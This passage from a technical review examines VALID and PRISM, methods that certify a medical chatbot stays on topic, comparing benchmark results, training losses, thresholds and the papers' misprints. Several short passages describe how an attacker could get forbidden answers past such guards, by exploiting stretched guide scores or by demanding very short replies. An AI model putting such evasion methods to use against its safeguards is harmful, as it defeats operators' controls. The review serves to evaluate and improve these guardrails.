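For comparison, Jin and colleagues found that a single human scored 78.0 per cent, and that answering "yes" every time would score 55.2 per cent. The target on its own is fairly close to the human score. With a certificate of $10^{-10}$, the system scores below always answering "yes", although a program that always answered "yes" would not have to pass the guide's check. Emde and colleagues write on their project page that at $10^{-10}$ the model "still has enough freedom to respond to medical questions correctly". The system does answer nearly half of the questions correctly, but the check rejects about a third of the target's correct answers.

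The loss at $10^{-5}$ is smaller than the earlier results suggest. With the same certificate, the system falsely rejected 15 per cent of the PubMedQA answers, but only 9 per cent of the items that the target got right in the benchmark. If both figures described the same checks on 1,000 items, the system would have rejected 67 of the 734 items that the target got right and 83 of the 266 that it got wrong. Such a large difference is possible but unlikely, because the target's choice of label is separate from the check on the long answer. The prompts may have differed between the two tests, but adding the abstract to the prompt should make the conclusion more likely under the target and so lead to more rejections. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

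A larger problem is that the target never writes an answer in this benchmark. It chooses a label, and the check scores a conclusion that human researchers wrote. A chatbot's user would receive the target's own explanation, which might fail the check even if the human conclusion passed. The explanation might also pass the check and be wrong, even if the target would have chosen the right label. Since the system sorted generated answers worse than dataset answers, the benchmark probably makes the certified system look more useful than it would be in practice. A fairer test would have the target write its own answers, run the check on them and ask a clinician to judge those that pass.

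### A second benchmark with exam questions

Emde and colleagues repeated the procedure on MMLU-Med, the medical and related subjects they selected from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions. One question is about Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder. The target has to pick the correct answer from four options, and the check scores the text of that answer, "It is a cause of ophthalmoplegia" (weakness of the eye muscles).

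The scores were much lower than on PubMedQA. The system got 37.1 per cent at $\epsilon = 1$ and 14.1 per cent at $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$, while random guessing without the check would get about 25 per cent. With a looser threshold, at which the median constriction ratio for off-topic answers was $10^5$, the score rose to 65 per cent. The stricter system therefore rejected many correct answers from the target model. Emde and colleagues call the evidence mixed and note that these figures replace erroneous results in an earlier version of the paper.

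Emde and colleagues traced the refusals to the difference between the exam answers and the guide's training text. Many MMLU-Med answers had guide scores similar to those of PubMedQA conclusions, but a long tail scored as low as the off-topic passages from SQuAD. Any threshold strict enough to give those passages small bounds will also reject that tail, including correct medical answers. The researchers believe training the guide on exam-style questions and answers would improve the scores considerably, but leave this for future work.

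## Does a guide built from a pretrained model perform better?

VALID's guide refused many correct exam answers because it had learned medical language from one kind of text. PRISM (PRetrained In-domain Score for Model certification) instead starts from Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on general text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it in four ways. Two versions sorted answers clearly better than VALID in their experiments, though it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the pretraining.

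### Why the untuned model is a poor guide

Zhang and colleagues measure sorting partly by AUC, the share of pairs of medical and off-topic answers that the guide ranks correctly. The untuned Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.286 on dataset answers and 0.264 on answers the target wrote, both well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It scores even lower on two collections of real chatbot conversations, with 0.187 on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.148 on WildChat.

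These scores are so far below one half that reversing the test would make the model a fairly good detector, with an AUC of 0.85 on WildChat. But the reversed test would release the answers to which the target assigns much higher probability than the guide does, and there would be no bound on them.

The untuned guide probably fails because it is too similar to the target. If $G(y)$ is close to the likelihood that the target would give the answer without a prompt, the log ratio is roughly

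$$\log \frac{L(y|x)}{L(y)},$$

which measures how much the prompt helps to predict the answer, whatever the subject. The conclusion of a research paper is short and depends heavily on the question, so the prompt helps a lot per token. A long chat answer about holidays in Portugal soon provides its own context, and after a few sentences the guide can predict the next word almost as well as the target can.

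### The training examples

The roughly 20,000 medical training answers are a random tenth of PubMedQA's training pairs. Zhang and colleagues chose this limit to imitate an organisation with little text of its own.

A similar number of off-topic answers come from three sources. About 5,800 are SQuAD passages, left from 98,200 after the researchers removed medical topics and answers shorter than 10 tokens. Another 6,800 are ChatGPT's first replies in conversations that users shared (the ShareGPT dataset). The last 6,800 come from Magpie, a synthetic dataset in which Llama 3.1 70B wrote both the requests and the answers. The target model belongs to the same family, so its off-topic answers probably resemble Magpie's.

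### Four ways to train the guide

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize a number called the loss. The four versions of PRISM use different losses. Below, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathbb{T}}$ stands for the medical training answers and $\mathcal{D}_{\mathbb{F}}$ for the off-topic ones.

**Gradient ascent (GA)** raises the likelihood of medical answers and lowers that of off-topic ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathbb{T}}}[\log G(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathbb{F}}}[\log G(y)] .$$

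The first term is the ordinary loss for training a language model, which can't fall below zero, but the second term can decrease without limit. Once the guide gives an off-topic answer a likelihood of $e^{-200}$, it already distinguishes the two kinds of answer easily, but training can still reduce the loss by pushing the likelihood to $e^{-2000}$ or $e^{-20000}$. Researchers who use this method to make models forget data know that it can badly damage the model. Zhang and colleagues make only one pass over the data with GA, compared with two for the classifier and five for the other versions.

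**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** keeps the first term but limits the second by comparing the guide with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathbb{T}}}[\log G(y)] + \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathbb{F}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{G(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right] .$$

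Let $d = \log\big(G(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. The second term pushes $d$ down with a force of $2/(1+e^{-\beta d})$. If the guide starts as a copy of the reference, $d$ is zero and the force is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the force falls to about 0.013 when $d$ reaches $-50$, so further training barely lowers $d$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the force stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

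**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** is a common way of training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the better answer $y_w$ is a random medical one and the worse answer $y_l$ a random off-topic one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{G(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{G(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

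The loss depends only on the difference in likelihood between the medical answer and the off-topic one. The guide could therefore make medical answers less likely and still reduce the loss, provided that the likelihood of off-topic answers fell further.

**Binary classification (BC)** gives up on token probabilities. The researchers attach a new output to the model that produces a single number $s(y)$ for the whole answer, and train it with labels $z$, which are 1 for medical answers and 0 for off-topic ones:

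$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[z \log \sigma(s(y)) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(s(y))\big)\right] .$$

The printed formula omits the first logarithm, presumably by mistake. The loss is the usual one for training a classifier, and it is practically zero once $s(y)$ is about 10 for medical answers and $-10$ for the others.

### How well each version sorts answers

The first test uses 1,000 off-topic answers from the same three sources as the training data. In the table, "dataset" means answers taken from the datasets, and "target" means the target's answers to the same questions.

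| Guide | False rejections, dataset | True rejections, dataset | False rejections, target | True rejections, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untuned | 3.1% | 19.6% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| VALID, 20,000 pairs | 4.1% | 96.4% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| VALID, 200,000 pairs | 2.7% | 92.4% | 9.4% | 90.5% |
| PRISM-GA | 1.6% | 96.8% | 3.1% | 97.6% |
| PRISM-NPO | 1.2% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 92.3% |
| PRISM-DPO | 1.6% | 97.5% | 5.8% | 95.0% |
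| PRISM-BC | 0.1% | 100% | 8.6% | 98.5% |

(The last figure for NPO may be a misprint for 95.3 per cent, which would match its printed F1 score of 0.960.)

The classifier is almost perfect on dataset answers. A chatbot would have to check the target's own answers, though, and the classifier refuses 8.6 per cent of the medical ones, nearly as many as VALID. GA refuses 3.1 per cent of these and catches 97.6 per cent of the off-topic answers, so on these figures it is the best version for practical use.

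The classifier may have learned partly to recognise who wrote an answer. Its medical examples come from PubMedQA, where the long answers are researchers' conclusions, while two thirds of its off-topic examples are chatbot replies. If it treats a chatbot's style as a sign of being off topic, it will wrongly reject some of the target's medical answers. Emde and colleagues dealt with this by training their guide on the target's medical answers in a second stage. Zhang and colleagues don't mention doing the same for PRISM.

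Zhang and colleagues retrained VALID's guide on 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs, and every version had a higher F1 score on dataset answers than the released guide, which was trained on 200,000. They suspect that a guide trained from scratch needs far more data before it improves steadily. The thresholds they report suggest another explanation. The best threshold fell from 8.4 with 5,000 pairs to 4.8 with 200,000, so the guide's predictions of medical text were getting closer to the target's. But the guide also learns general English from medical text, so its scores for off-topic text probably rose as well.

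### Conversations from new sources

For a harder test, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 non-medical conversations each from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. No version of PRISM had trained on either collection.

| Guide | F1, LMSYS | F1, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, 20,000 pairs | 0.918 | 0.953 |
| VALID, 200,000 pairs | 0.916 | 0.968 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.959 | 0.961 |
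| PRISM-BC | 0.994 | 0.994 |

With 1,000 off-topic answers, an F1 of 0.994 means about 12 false positives and false negatives combined, and 0.916 means about 170, so the improvement on LMSYS is large. On WildChat, VALID with 200,000 pairs beats DPO and almost matches NPO, although Zhang and colleagues describe the PRISM versions as consistently better.

WildChat also somewhat resembles the training data, because its answers come from the models behind ChatGPT, and a third of PRISM's off-topic training examples are ChatGPT replies. The medical answers in these tests presumably still come from PubMedQA, so the classifier could again do well by distinguishing research conclusions from chat.

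The advantage is clearer for the domain certificate. On LMSYS, only GA and BC reached a certificate below one while rejecting fewer than 20 per cent of medical answers. GA gave the tightest bounds when a false rejection rate above 5 per cent was acceptable, but only BC gave a useful certificate at lower rates.

A smaller test on Shakespeare's plays gave a similar ranking. BC and GA scored 1.000 and 0.997 on F1, VALID 0.968 and DPO 0.961.

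### Is it the pretraining?

Unlike VALID's guide, PRISM's starts from a pretrained model and also trains on off-topic answers it should reject. Zhang and colleagues don't test these two changes separately. They could have fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on medical answers alone, or trained a small model from scratch on both medical and off-topic answers. If the small model had done as well as PRISM, the off-topic answers would explain PRISM's performance, and the operator could use a much smaller guide.

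The results show that pretraining alone isn't enough. The untuned model is worse than guessing. NPO and DPO start from the same model and use the same examples as GA and BC, but they often do only slightly better than VALID, and sometimes do worse.

Zhang and colleagues also tried Qwen3-0.6B, a model half the size from another family, and concluded that PRISM is robust to the choice of guide. This is true of BC, whose F1 score on the medical test was 0.999. Their text gives its false rejection rate as $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ but their table gives 0.001; the first figure seems to be a garbled copy of the threshold, $-1.10$. GA got noticeably worse with Qwen. It refused 10.4 per cent of medical answers, compared with 1.6 per cent with the Llama guide, and its F1 score fell from 0.976 to 0.943, slightly below VALID's 0.947.

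### The certified benchmark

Zhang and colleagues repeated the PubMedQA benchmark in which the target has to choose the right label and the guide has to accept the researchers' conclusion. Without a check, the target scored 72.5 per cent, close to the 73.4 per cent Emde and colleagues found.

| System | Score at $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | Score at $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, as its developers reported | 66.7% | 47.7% |
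| VALID, in the PRISM paper | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-NPO | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM-DPO | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

BC wrongly rejects about one item in a thousand at either certificate. Its scores for medical and off-topic answers must be so far apart that the threshold can move a long way without reaching the medical ones. This is an impressive result, but the check used conclusions written by researchers. BC makes many more false rejections on the target's answers.

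GA performs far better than VALID when both sets of scores come from the same paper, but slightly worse when VALID's scores are the ones its developers published.

### Why did VALID score so much lower?

The gap of 35 points at one certificate and 47 at the other is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues used the guide that Emde and colleagues released and don't discuss the gap.

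One possible cause is a broader set of off-topic answers. A domain certificate depends on the worst answer in the test set, so a few chat replies that VALID's guide scores too highly could force the threshold down for every medical answer. Emde and colleagues used only SQuAD. Zhang and colleagues had a mixed test set that included chat replies, but they don't say which set they used here, only that they followed the original set-up, which could mean SQuAD alone.

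Their other results fit the broader set. The released guide rejected 99 per cent of off-topic answers in its developers' test and 92.4 per cent in the mixed test, so the mixed answers were harder for it. On the benchmark, it lost 56 per cent of the target's correct items at $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, similar to the false rejection rate of more than 50 per cent it needed on LMSYS.

The steep fall between the two certificates is another clue. Tightening $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$ takes 16.6 bits from an answer's total allowance, which hardly affects the threshold if the worst answer is long. But if the worst answer is a five-token chat reply and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, the threshold can be at most 3.3 for the first certificate and 0 for the second. Hardly any medical answers pass at a threshold of 0, which would explain a score of 0.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues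 removed SQuAD answers shorter than 10 tokens but don't mention a minimum length for the chat replies.

There are other possible explanations. Emde and colleagues released a guide from each of their two training stages, and Zhang and colleagues don't identify which one they used. The second-stage guide has learned how a chatbot writes, so it might give off-topic chat replies higher scores. The target model may also differ, because one of Zhang and colleagues' captions names the Instruct version of Llama-3-8B, while Emde and colleagues give only the general name. The two teams may have used different prompts as well.

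The paper doesn't settle the question, but running the released guide on SQuAD alone would do much to settle it. Until someone does that, the benchmark is good evidence that BC and GA beat VALID under the PRISM paper's conditions, but VALID's 0.4 per cent shouldn't replace its developers' figure.

### What a constriction ratio of 14,997 means

In the PRISM paper, the median constriction ratio for off-topic dataset answers is 155 for VALID with 200,000 pairs, 3,217 for BC, 14,997 for GA and $-365$ for the untuned Llama model. A ratio of two positive numbers can't be negative, so these must be logarithms, although Zhang and colleagues don't label them as such or give the base. If they used base 10, as Emde and colleagues did, GA's bound for a typical off-topic answer is $10^{14,997}$ times smaller than the target's likelihood. If they used natural logarithms, the factor would be about $10^{6,500}$.

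Part of this comes from length, since chat replies are usually much longer than SQuAD passages. VALID's own median was 19 in its developers' test and 155 here. A different logarithm base could account for another factor of 2.3.

The rest depends on the scale of the guide's scores. The proof of the bound works for any positive score that depends only on the answer, so an operator can stretch the scale. If the operator raises the guide's score for every answer to the tenth power, the log ratios for the two 20-token answers in the earlier worked example become much larger, and the operator has to raise the threshold to match.

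| | Original score | Tenth power |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold $k$ | 2 | 50 |
| Log ratio per token, medical answer | 1 | 39.9 |
| Log ratio per token, off-topic answer | 3.3 | 63.1 |
| Medical answer | released | released |
| Off-topic answer | rejected | rejected |
| Constriction ratio, off-topic answer | $10^{8}$ | $10^{79}$ |

The system makes the same decisions as before, and the guide contains no new medical knowledge, but the exponent is ten times as large. The new bound is valid but has little practical value for a single answer. A bound of $10^{-25}$ would already leave less than one chance in a million of ever getting that answer, even at ten requests a second since the Big Bang.

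However, stretching weakens the protection against off-topic answers that the guide scores wrongly. A 20-token off-topic answer that the guide wrongly scores at 0.04 per token has a bound of about $10^{-16}$ with the original score. With the stretched score, its bound is above one, so an attacker could get it every time. The further an operator stretches the scale, the less the target's probabilities matter, and the more the system resembles a filter that applies a fixed rule to the answer. Such a filter protects almost perfectly against the off-topic answers it recognises, but it gives no protection against those it misses.

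Very small bounds have one advantage that Zhang and colleagues don't mention. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each extra token multiplies the number of possible answers by about $10^{5.1}$. If the bounds shrink faster than that as answers get longer, the bounds for all possible wordings add up to less than one. GA's median ratio is large enough for this even in answers of 1,000 tokens, whether the logarithm is natural or to base 10. But the sum covers only wordings that the guide scores equally low, and nobody can list the forbidden wordings that it would mistake for medicine. A fixed filter gives the same protection more simply.

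In the experiments, the ratio was only loosely tied to sorting. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the Llama guide with Qwen, GA refused more than six times as many medical answers, yet its median ratio rose from 14,997 to 25,831. BC sorted as well as before, and its ratio rose from 3,217 to 54,580.

Their experiment with DPO's $\beta$ shows the same thing:

| $\beta$ | False rejections | True rejections | F1 | Median log constriction ratio |
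|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.7% | 99.2% | 0.978 | 892 |
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 99.6% | 0.971 | 806 |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 97.5% | 0.979 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 78.5% | 0.808 | 8.9 |

Between the first and third rows, the F1 score hardly changes, while the logarithm of the ratio falls by a factor of almost 19. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between tight bounds and good detection. The DPO formula may offer a simpler explanation. Training almost stops once the difference between the two answers' scores, multiplied by $\beta$, reaches about 5, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the scores move further apart before this happens. Multiplying the printed ratio by $\beta$ gives 8.1, 4.8 and 4.4 for the last three rows, roughly as this explanation predicts. The first row gives only 0.9, probably because training ended before the scores had moved that far apart.

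### How does the classifier's score enter the test?

The other three guides produce a likelihood that VALID's test can use directly. The classifier's score $s(y)$ can be negative, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they turn it into $G(y)$. They might treat $s(y)$ as the logarithm of $G(y)$, use the probability $\sigma(s(y))$, or multiply the score by the length of the answer. The bound holds for each of these choices, but its size would vary greatly between them.

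Unless the answers were very short, the researchers probably multiplied BC's score by the number of tokens or stretched it in some other way. In a test on mathematics questions presented as medical stories, BC rejected every off-topic answer at a threshold of 12.8 per token. The target's log likelihood is never above zero, so the logarithm of $G(y)$ for a 100-token answer must have been below $-1,280$, but a classifier gains almost nothing from scores below about $-10$. If the researchers did stretch the score, BC's constriction ratios would depend heavily on how they scaled it.

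The code would answer the question, but the published paper gives no link to it, only a promise to release it with the final version. Emde and colleagues have released their code for VALID. An operator who wants to use PRISM-BC would have to choose a conversion and recompute the certificates, and could not count on reproducing the published ratios.

### Later work

As of October 2026, PRISM seems to be the only published method that builds directly on VALID, and nothing published seems to build on PRISM. Recent work on related problems uses other approaches.

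*Fence* (2026) describes small guard models, each made for one application. Its off-topic guard is a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, about the size of PRISM's main guide. The guard checks the user's request and comes with no certificate. The developers used 500 real requests to generate synthetic training data. On a test of 154 acceptable and 46 unacceptable requests, the guard had a macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.44 for the untuned Gemma model.

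The untuned model probably flagged almost nothing, because a guard that accepted every request would have the same score of 0.44 and the same 77 per cent accuracy. As with PRISM, a small pretrained model needed examples of what to reject. The fine-tuned guard's score is still far below the 0.99 that PRISM's classifier reached on chat collections. The tasks differ, and requests near the edge of a real product's subject are probably much harder to sort than research conclusions and general chat.

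*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* recommends using its certified prompts as one of several defences, because the certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

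## Which answers does the guide sort wrongly, and what counts as medical?

The guide scores an answer without its question, so the score can't reflect any meaning that depends on what the user asked. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax-advice chatbot. "Once a year" is a good answer when a user asks how often a tax report is due. The system might also release it to a user who asks how often to shower, for whom it is terrible advice.

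For a medical chatbot, "Once a year" is the right answer to a question about flu vaccines but an off-topic answer to one about tax returns. The target sees the question, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the guide gives each of the answer's three tokens a probability of 0.05, and the threshold is $k = 2$.

| Question | Target's probability per token | Log ratio per token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
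| How often do I need a flu vaccine? | 0.6 | 3.58 bits | rejected |
| How often is a tax return due? | 0.6 | 3.58 bits | rejected |
| How often should I shower? | 0.1 | 1 bit | released |

No threshold can release the first answer and reject the second. Any threshold that releases the first also releases the third, because the test is easier to pass for answers that the target is unlikely to give. The user's main protection from the bad advice about showering is that the target would rarely give it, about one time in a thousand here.

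Mistakes within medicine can be more serious. "Once a day" is correct for many blood pressure tablets, but people who take methotrexate for arthritis usually take it once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The guide gives "Once a day" the same score in both cases.

### Answers that restate the question

Emde and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the target to give explicit answers that repeat the question's key words, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the same for PRISM. The target would then answer "You need to file a tax return once a year", and a medical guide should give "tax return" a low score. The answer would also be longer, which usually tightens the bound for off-topic text.

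Neither paper tests this remedy, and it could cause more wrong refusals. If a patient asks about ibuprofen, the target will almost certainly repeat the word at the right point in the answer. The guide isn't given the question, so it might assign the word a probability of one in a thousand. That word adds about 10 bits to the log ratio, or 1 bit per token in a ten-token answer.

An attacker could also undo the effect of the fine-tuning by telling the target to answer in three words. The bound for "Once a year" would then be the same as before. Restating the question only helps the guide recognise the subject, and an answer can be explicitly medical and still dangerous, as in "Take your methotrexate once a day".

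### Very short answers

Emde and colleagues use their 10-token minimum to keep ambiguous phrases, such as "10 million people every year", out of the medical test. They argue that real answers should usually be longer than that because modern language models are wordy.

This is reasonable for ordinary use, but a user can ask for a short answer. For example, a student could paste in a multiple-choice history exam and ask for letters only. The guide would then have to decide whether "B" is medical, which is impossible without the question.

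The filter also removes many of the answers that the guide is most likely to sort wrongly. In the PRISM paper, only 6 per cent of SQuAD's answers remained after the same minimum length was applied and medical topics were removed. An operator could apply the minimum to the live system and reject every shorter answer. The certificate would still hold, but the chatbot could no longer reply "Yes, with food" when a patient needed only a short answer.

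### Mathematics problems

Zhang and colleagues found many mathematics answers among the off-topic ones that VALID's released guide had accepted, so they built a test from 900 mathematics questions. VALID rejected 94.3 per cent of the mathematics answers and wrongly refused 6.4 per cent of the medical ones. Every version of PRISM rejected at least 99.7 per cent and wrongly refused at most 0.4 per cent. The comparison favours PRISM somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues chose mathematics after seeing VALID fail at it.

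For a harder test, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 100 mathematics problems as medical stories. VALID rejected 86 of them, although its F1 score fell to 0.482 and the researchers concluded that such stories easily trick it.

The low score comes largely from the sizes of the two groups. F1 depends on the number of correct rejections, wrong rejections and misses. The printed figures fit a comparison of the 100 stories with 1,000 medical answers. VALID wrongly refused 17.1 per cent of the medical answers, which makes 171, and missed 14 stories, so

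$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 86}{2 \times 86 + 171 + 14} = 0.482 .$$

With 1,000 stories and the same error rates, the guide would correctly reject 860 and miss 140, and its F1 would be 0.85. The table gives this adjusted F1 for each guide, along with AUC, which doesn't depend on group sizes.

| Guide | False rejections | Stories rejected | F1 as printed | F1 with equal groups | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
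| VALID, 20,000 pairs | 28.3% | 88% | 0.374 | 0.81 | 0.876 |
| VALID, 200,000 pairs | 17.1% | 86% | 0.482 | 0.85 | 0.914 |
| PRISM-NPO | 2.5% | 99% | 0.884 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| PRISM-DPO | 4.3% | 99% | 0.818 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.6% | 100% | 0.971 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| PRISM-BC | 0% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

(The paper prints 0.06 as GA's false positive rate, but only 0.006 is consistent with its F1 score.)

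PRISM is still clearly better. The medical setting also made VALID worse, since its AUC was 0.982 on the plain mathematics questions, but the drop is much smaller than it appears from the printed F1 scores.

### One threshold for every test

Zhang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of these tests, the one that gave the largest difference between the true and false rejection rates. An operator can't do this, because the system has to use one threshold for every request.

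The released VALID guide had a threshold of 4.8 on the main dataset test, 4.3 on the plain mathematics and 3.6 on the medical stories. The researchers made the test stricter each time to catch more mathematics, and the false rejection rate rose from 2.7 to 6.4 and then to 17.1 per cent. The medical answers were probably the same each time, so the rise probably came from the stricter threshold and not from the guide getting worse at recognising them.

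If an operator kept the threshold at 4.8, the system would refuse only 2.7 per cent of the medical answers but would let more stories through, at least 28 of the 100. The difference between the percentage of stories rejected and the percentage of medical answers refused was largest at a threshold of 3.6, where it was 86 − 17.1 = 68.9 points. At 4.8, the system can therefore reject at most 68.9 + 2.7 = 71.6 per cent of the stories.

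PRISM-BC doesn't need a new threshold. It rejected all the stories at 12.8, and a lower threshold is stricter, so it would also have rejected them all at −1.1, the threshold from the plain mathematics test. At −1.1, it wrongly rejected only about one medical answer in a thousand.

### Is a dosage calculation off topic?

These results rest on the assumption that the medical stories should be rejected. Zhang and colleagues say the stories include dosage calculations, for example. A parent or nurse might well ask a medical chatbot how much paracetamol to give an 18-kilogram child at 15 milligrams per kilogram, which works out to 270 milligrams. Emde and colleagues advise deployers to decide what belongs in the domain by its meaning, and by that standard this question is medical.

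Other problems only have a medical setting, such as one about how many bandages are left in a box after a nurse uses some. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 stories are of each type. For an operator who wants the chatbot to help with doses, PRISM-BC's perfect score means it refused every such question in the test, and VALID's supposed misses may include some of its few correct decisions. It is also unclear how much medical language the guides saw, because they read only the answers, and the researchers describe how they made the questions but not the answers.

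In the VALID paper, Emde and colleagues include high school chemistry and high school psychology in their medical exam benchmark, MMLU-Med, so a chemistry calculation counts as medical. The PRISM paper, by contrast, counts a dosage calculation as off topic. Some of the exam answers that VALID refused may have been chemistry answers that a health service wouldn't need, but the researchers don't report scores by subject.

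They also removed biology articles liberally from SQuAD, including those on chloroplasts, mammals and *On the Origin of Species*. A fair test should keep doubtful cases out of the off-topic set, but this also removes the subjects closest to medicine. We therefore learn little from the results about how the guide would treat a question on evolution or veterinary care.

### False answers in medical language

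Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the guides could detect medical misinformation. They reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a convincing explanation for each false answer. For the question about statins before bypass surgery, the false version would explain why statins don't reduce atrial fibrillation.

The table gives each guide's AUC for separating the false answers from the true ones. The other columns compare the median log constriction ratio for these false answers with the median for ordinary off-topic answers from the main test.

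| Guide | AUC, false answers | Median ratio, false answers | Median ratio, off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untuned | 0.841 | 2.4 | −365 |
| VALID, 200,000 pairs | 0.801 | 2.1 | 155 |
| PRISM-GA | 0.835 | 4.3 | 14,997 |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.852 | 3.9 | 94 |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.860 | 6.0 | 48 |
| PRISM-BC | 0.924 | 6.1 | 3,217 |

The researchers suggest that gradient ascent may have damaged GA's factual reasoning, since it scored slightly below the untuned model.

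The ratios are small, so a typical false answer was only just over the threshold. If the logarithms are to base 10, BC's median of 6.1 corresponds to about 0.4 bits per token in a 50-token answer. A slightly looser threshold would release many of the false answers.

BC's AUC of 0.924 is suspiciously high for a test of medical knowledge. BC has about a billion parameters and is given neither the question nor the abstract. Jin and colleagues found that a person given both chose the right label 78 per cent of the time. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since AUC compares pairs of texts and the person chose between yes, no and maybe. Even so, BC is unlikely to have learned the results of so many individual studies.

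Writing style could explain much of the result, since BC's training may have taught it to treat chatbot prose as off topic. A chatbot wrote all the false answers, while the true ones were presumably the researchers' original conclusions, because the paper doesn't mention rewriting them. BC could therefore rank many of these answers correctly without judging whether they were true. BC can't be relying on style alone, because it accepted 91 per cent of the medical answers that the target wrote in the main test. But a high AUC only requires BC to score chatbot prose somewhat lower than researchers' prose.

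The test may also favour this result. A model usually gives high probability to text that it wrote, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which wrote the false answers, is either the target or a close relative of it. These answers would therefore tend to have higher log ratios even if they were true. Falsehood may lower the ratio, because a target that has learned the correct answer gives a false one a lower probability after the question, which makes the false answer easier to release.

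A fairer test would have the same model write both the true and the false explanations, at similar lengths. If BC's AUC then fell to about 0.5, style would account for its success.

Benchmarks designed to test factual accuracy give the detector more information. *MedHallu* (2025) also uses PubMedQA to generate false answers, and it can supply the detector with the relevant abstract. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, lists the change in F1 when the detector receives this knowledge among MedHallu's measures. VALID and PRISM can't use such information if it comes through the prompt, because their bound requires a score that depends only on the answer.

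### On topic and unsafe

The two papers disagree about whether the guide should reject false medical claims. Emde and colleagues take the forbidden set from text outside the target domain, so it doesn't include a false sentence about statins, which is still about medicine. Zhang and colleagues define the forbidden set as harmful, unsafe or inappropriate outputs and write that the guide should reject factually incorrect answers. An operator can calculate a bound for a false medical sentence under either definition, but a guide that has learned to recognise medicine will usually give the sentence a fairly high score, which makes the bound loose.

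Most of the healthcare risks that Hewitt and colleagues listed can occur in answers that are entirely about medicine. Of the 17 sources behind their categories, seven cover unsuitable topics and 15 cover inaccurate or harmful medical advice. Harmful advice includes recommending unproven therapies and failing to tell a patient to seek help. Other categories include ignoring a patient's circumstances and encouraging so much trust in the chatbot that the patient gives up treatment.

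Hewitt and colleagues count failing to respond to a patient's fears as unsafe, and a subject check could make this risk worse. "It's normal to feel frightened before an operation, and you can ask someone to stay with you" is a good answer to an anxious patient, but a guide trained on PubMedQA might well reject it because it contains little medical vocabulary and doesn't resemble a research conclusion. Neither paper tests such answers.

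### How well does PubMedQA stand for medicine?

PubMedQA covers many topics, including treatment outcomes, prognosis and risk factors, and Jin and colleagues report that nearly all the items are studies of humans. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) illustrates the dataset with an exception, a question about whether mitochondria help to remodel the leaves of the lace plant. A system that accepts the answer to this question gets credit for staying within medicine, although few health services would want their chatbot to discuss plant biology.

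The bigger difficulty is that the long answers, which average about 41 to 46 words, are written as research conclusions. The one about statins reads, "Our study indicated that preoperative statin therapy seems to reduce AF development after CABG." A patient would need something like "Taking a statin before your heart operation may lower your risk of an irregular heartbeat," which states the same facts in very different words. Research conclusions also rarely include advice to call an ambulance, rest for two days or ask a pharmacist.

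Clinical notes are different again because doctors and nurses write them in fragments and abbreviations, and an assistant that drafts or summarises notes has to do the same. Emde and colleagues mention a chatbot for clinicians looking up patient symptoms as a possible extension of their experiment, but the experiment contains no such text.

PubMedQA is in English, so a guide trained on it from scratch has had very little training in any other language. It would probably give a correct medical answer in Polish or Bengali a very low score, and the system would refuse it. PRISM's guide may do better because its developers started from a model already trained on other languages, but they don't report testing this. Hewitt and colleagues point out that some medical terms have no clear equivalent in a patient's own language, which would make checking harder still.

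### Patients' questions

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of VALID or PRISM on medical answers written for patients. The nearest evidence is that VALID rejected many of the exam answers in MMLU-Med because they differed from research conclusions. Answers written for patients probably differ from research conclusions at least as much.

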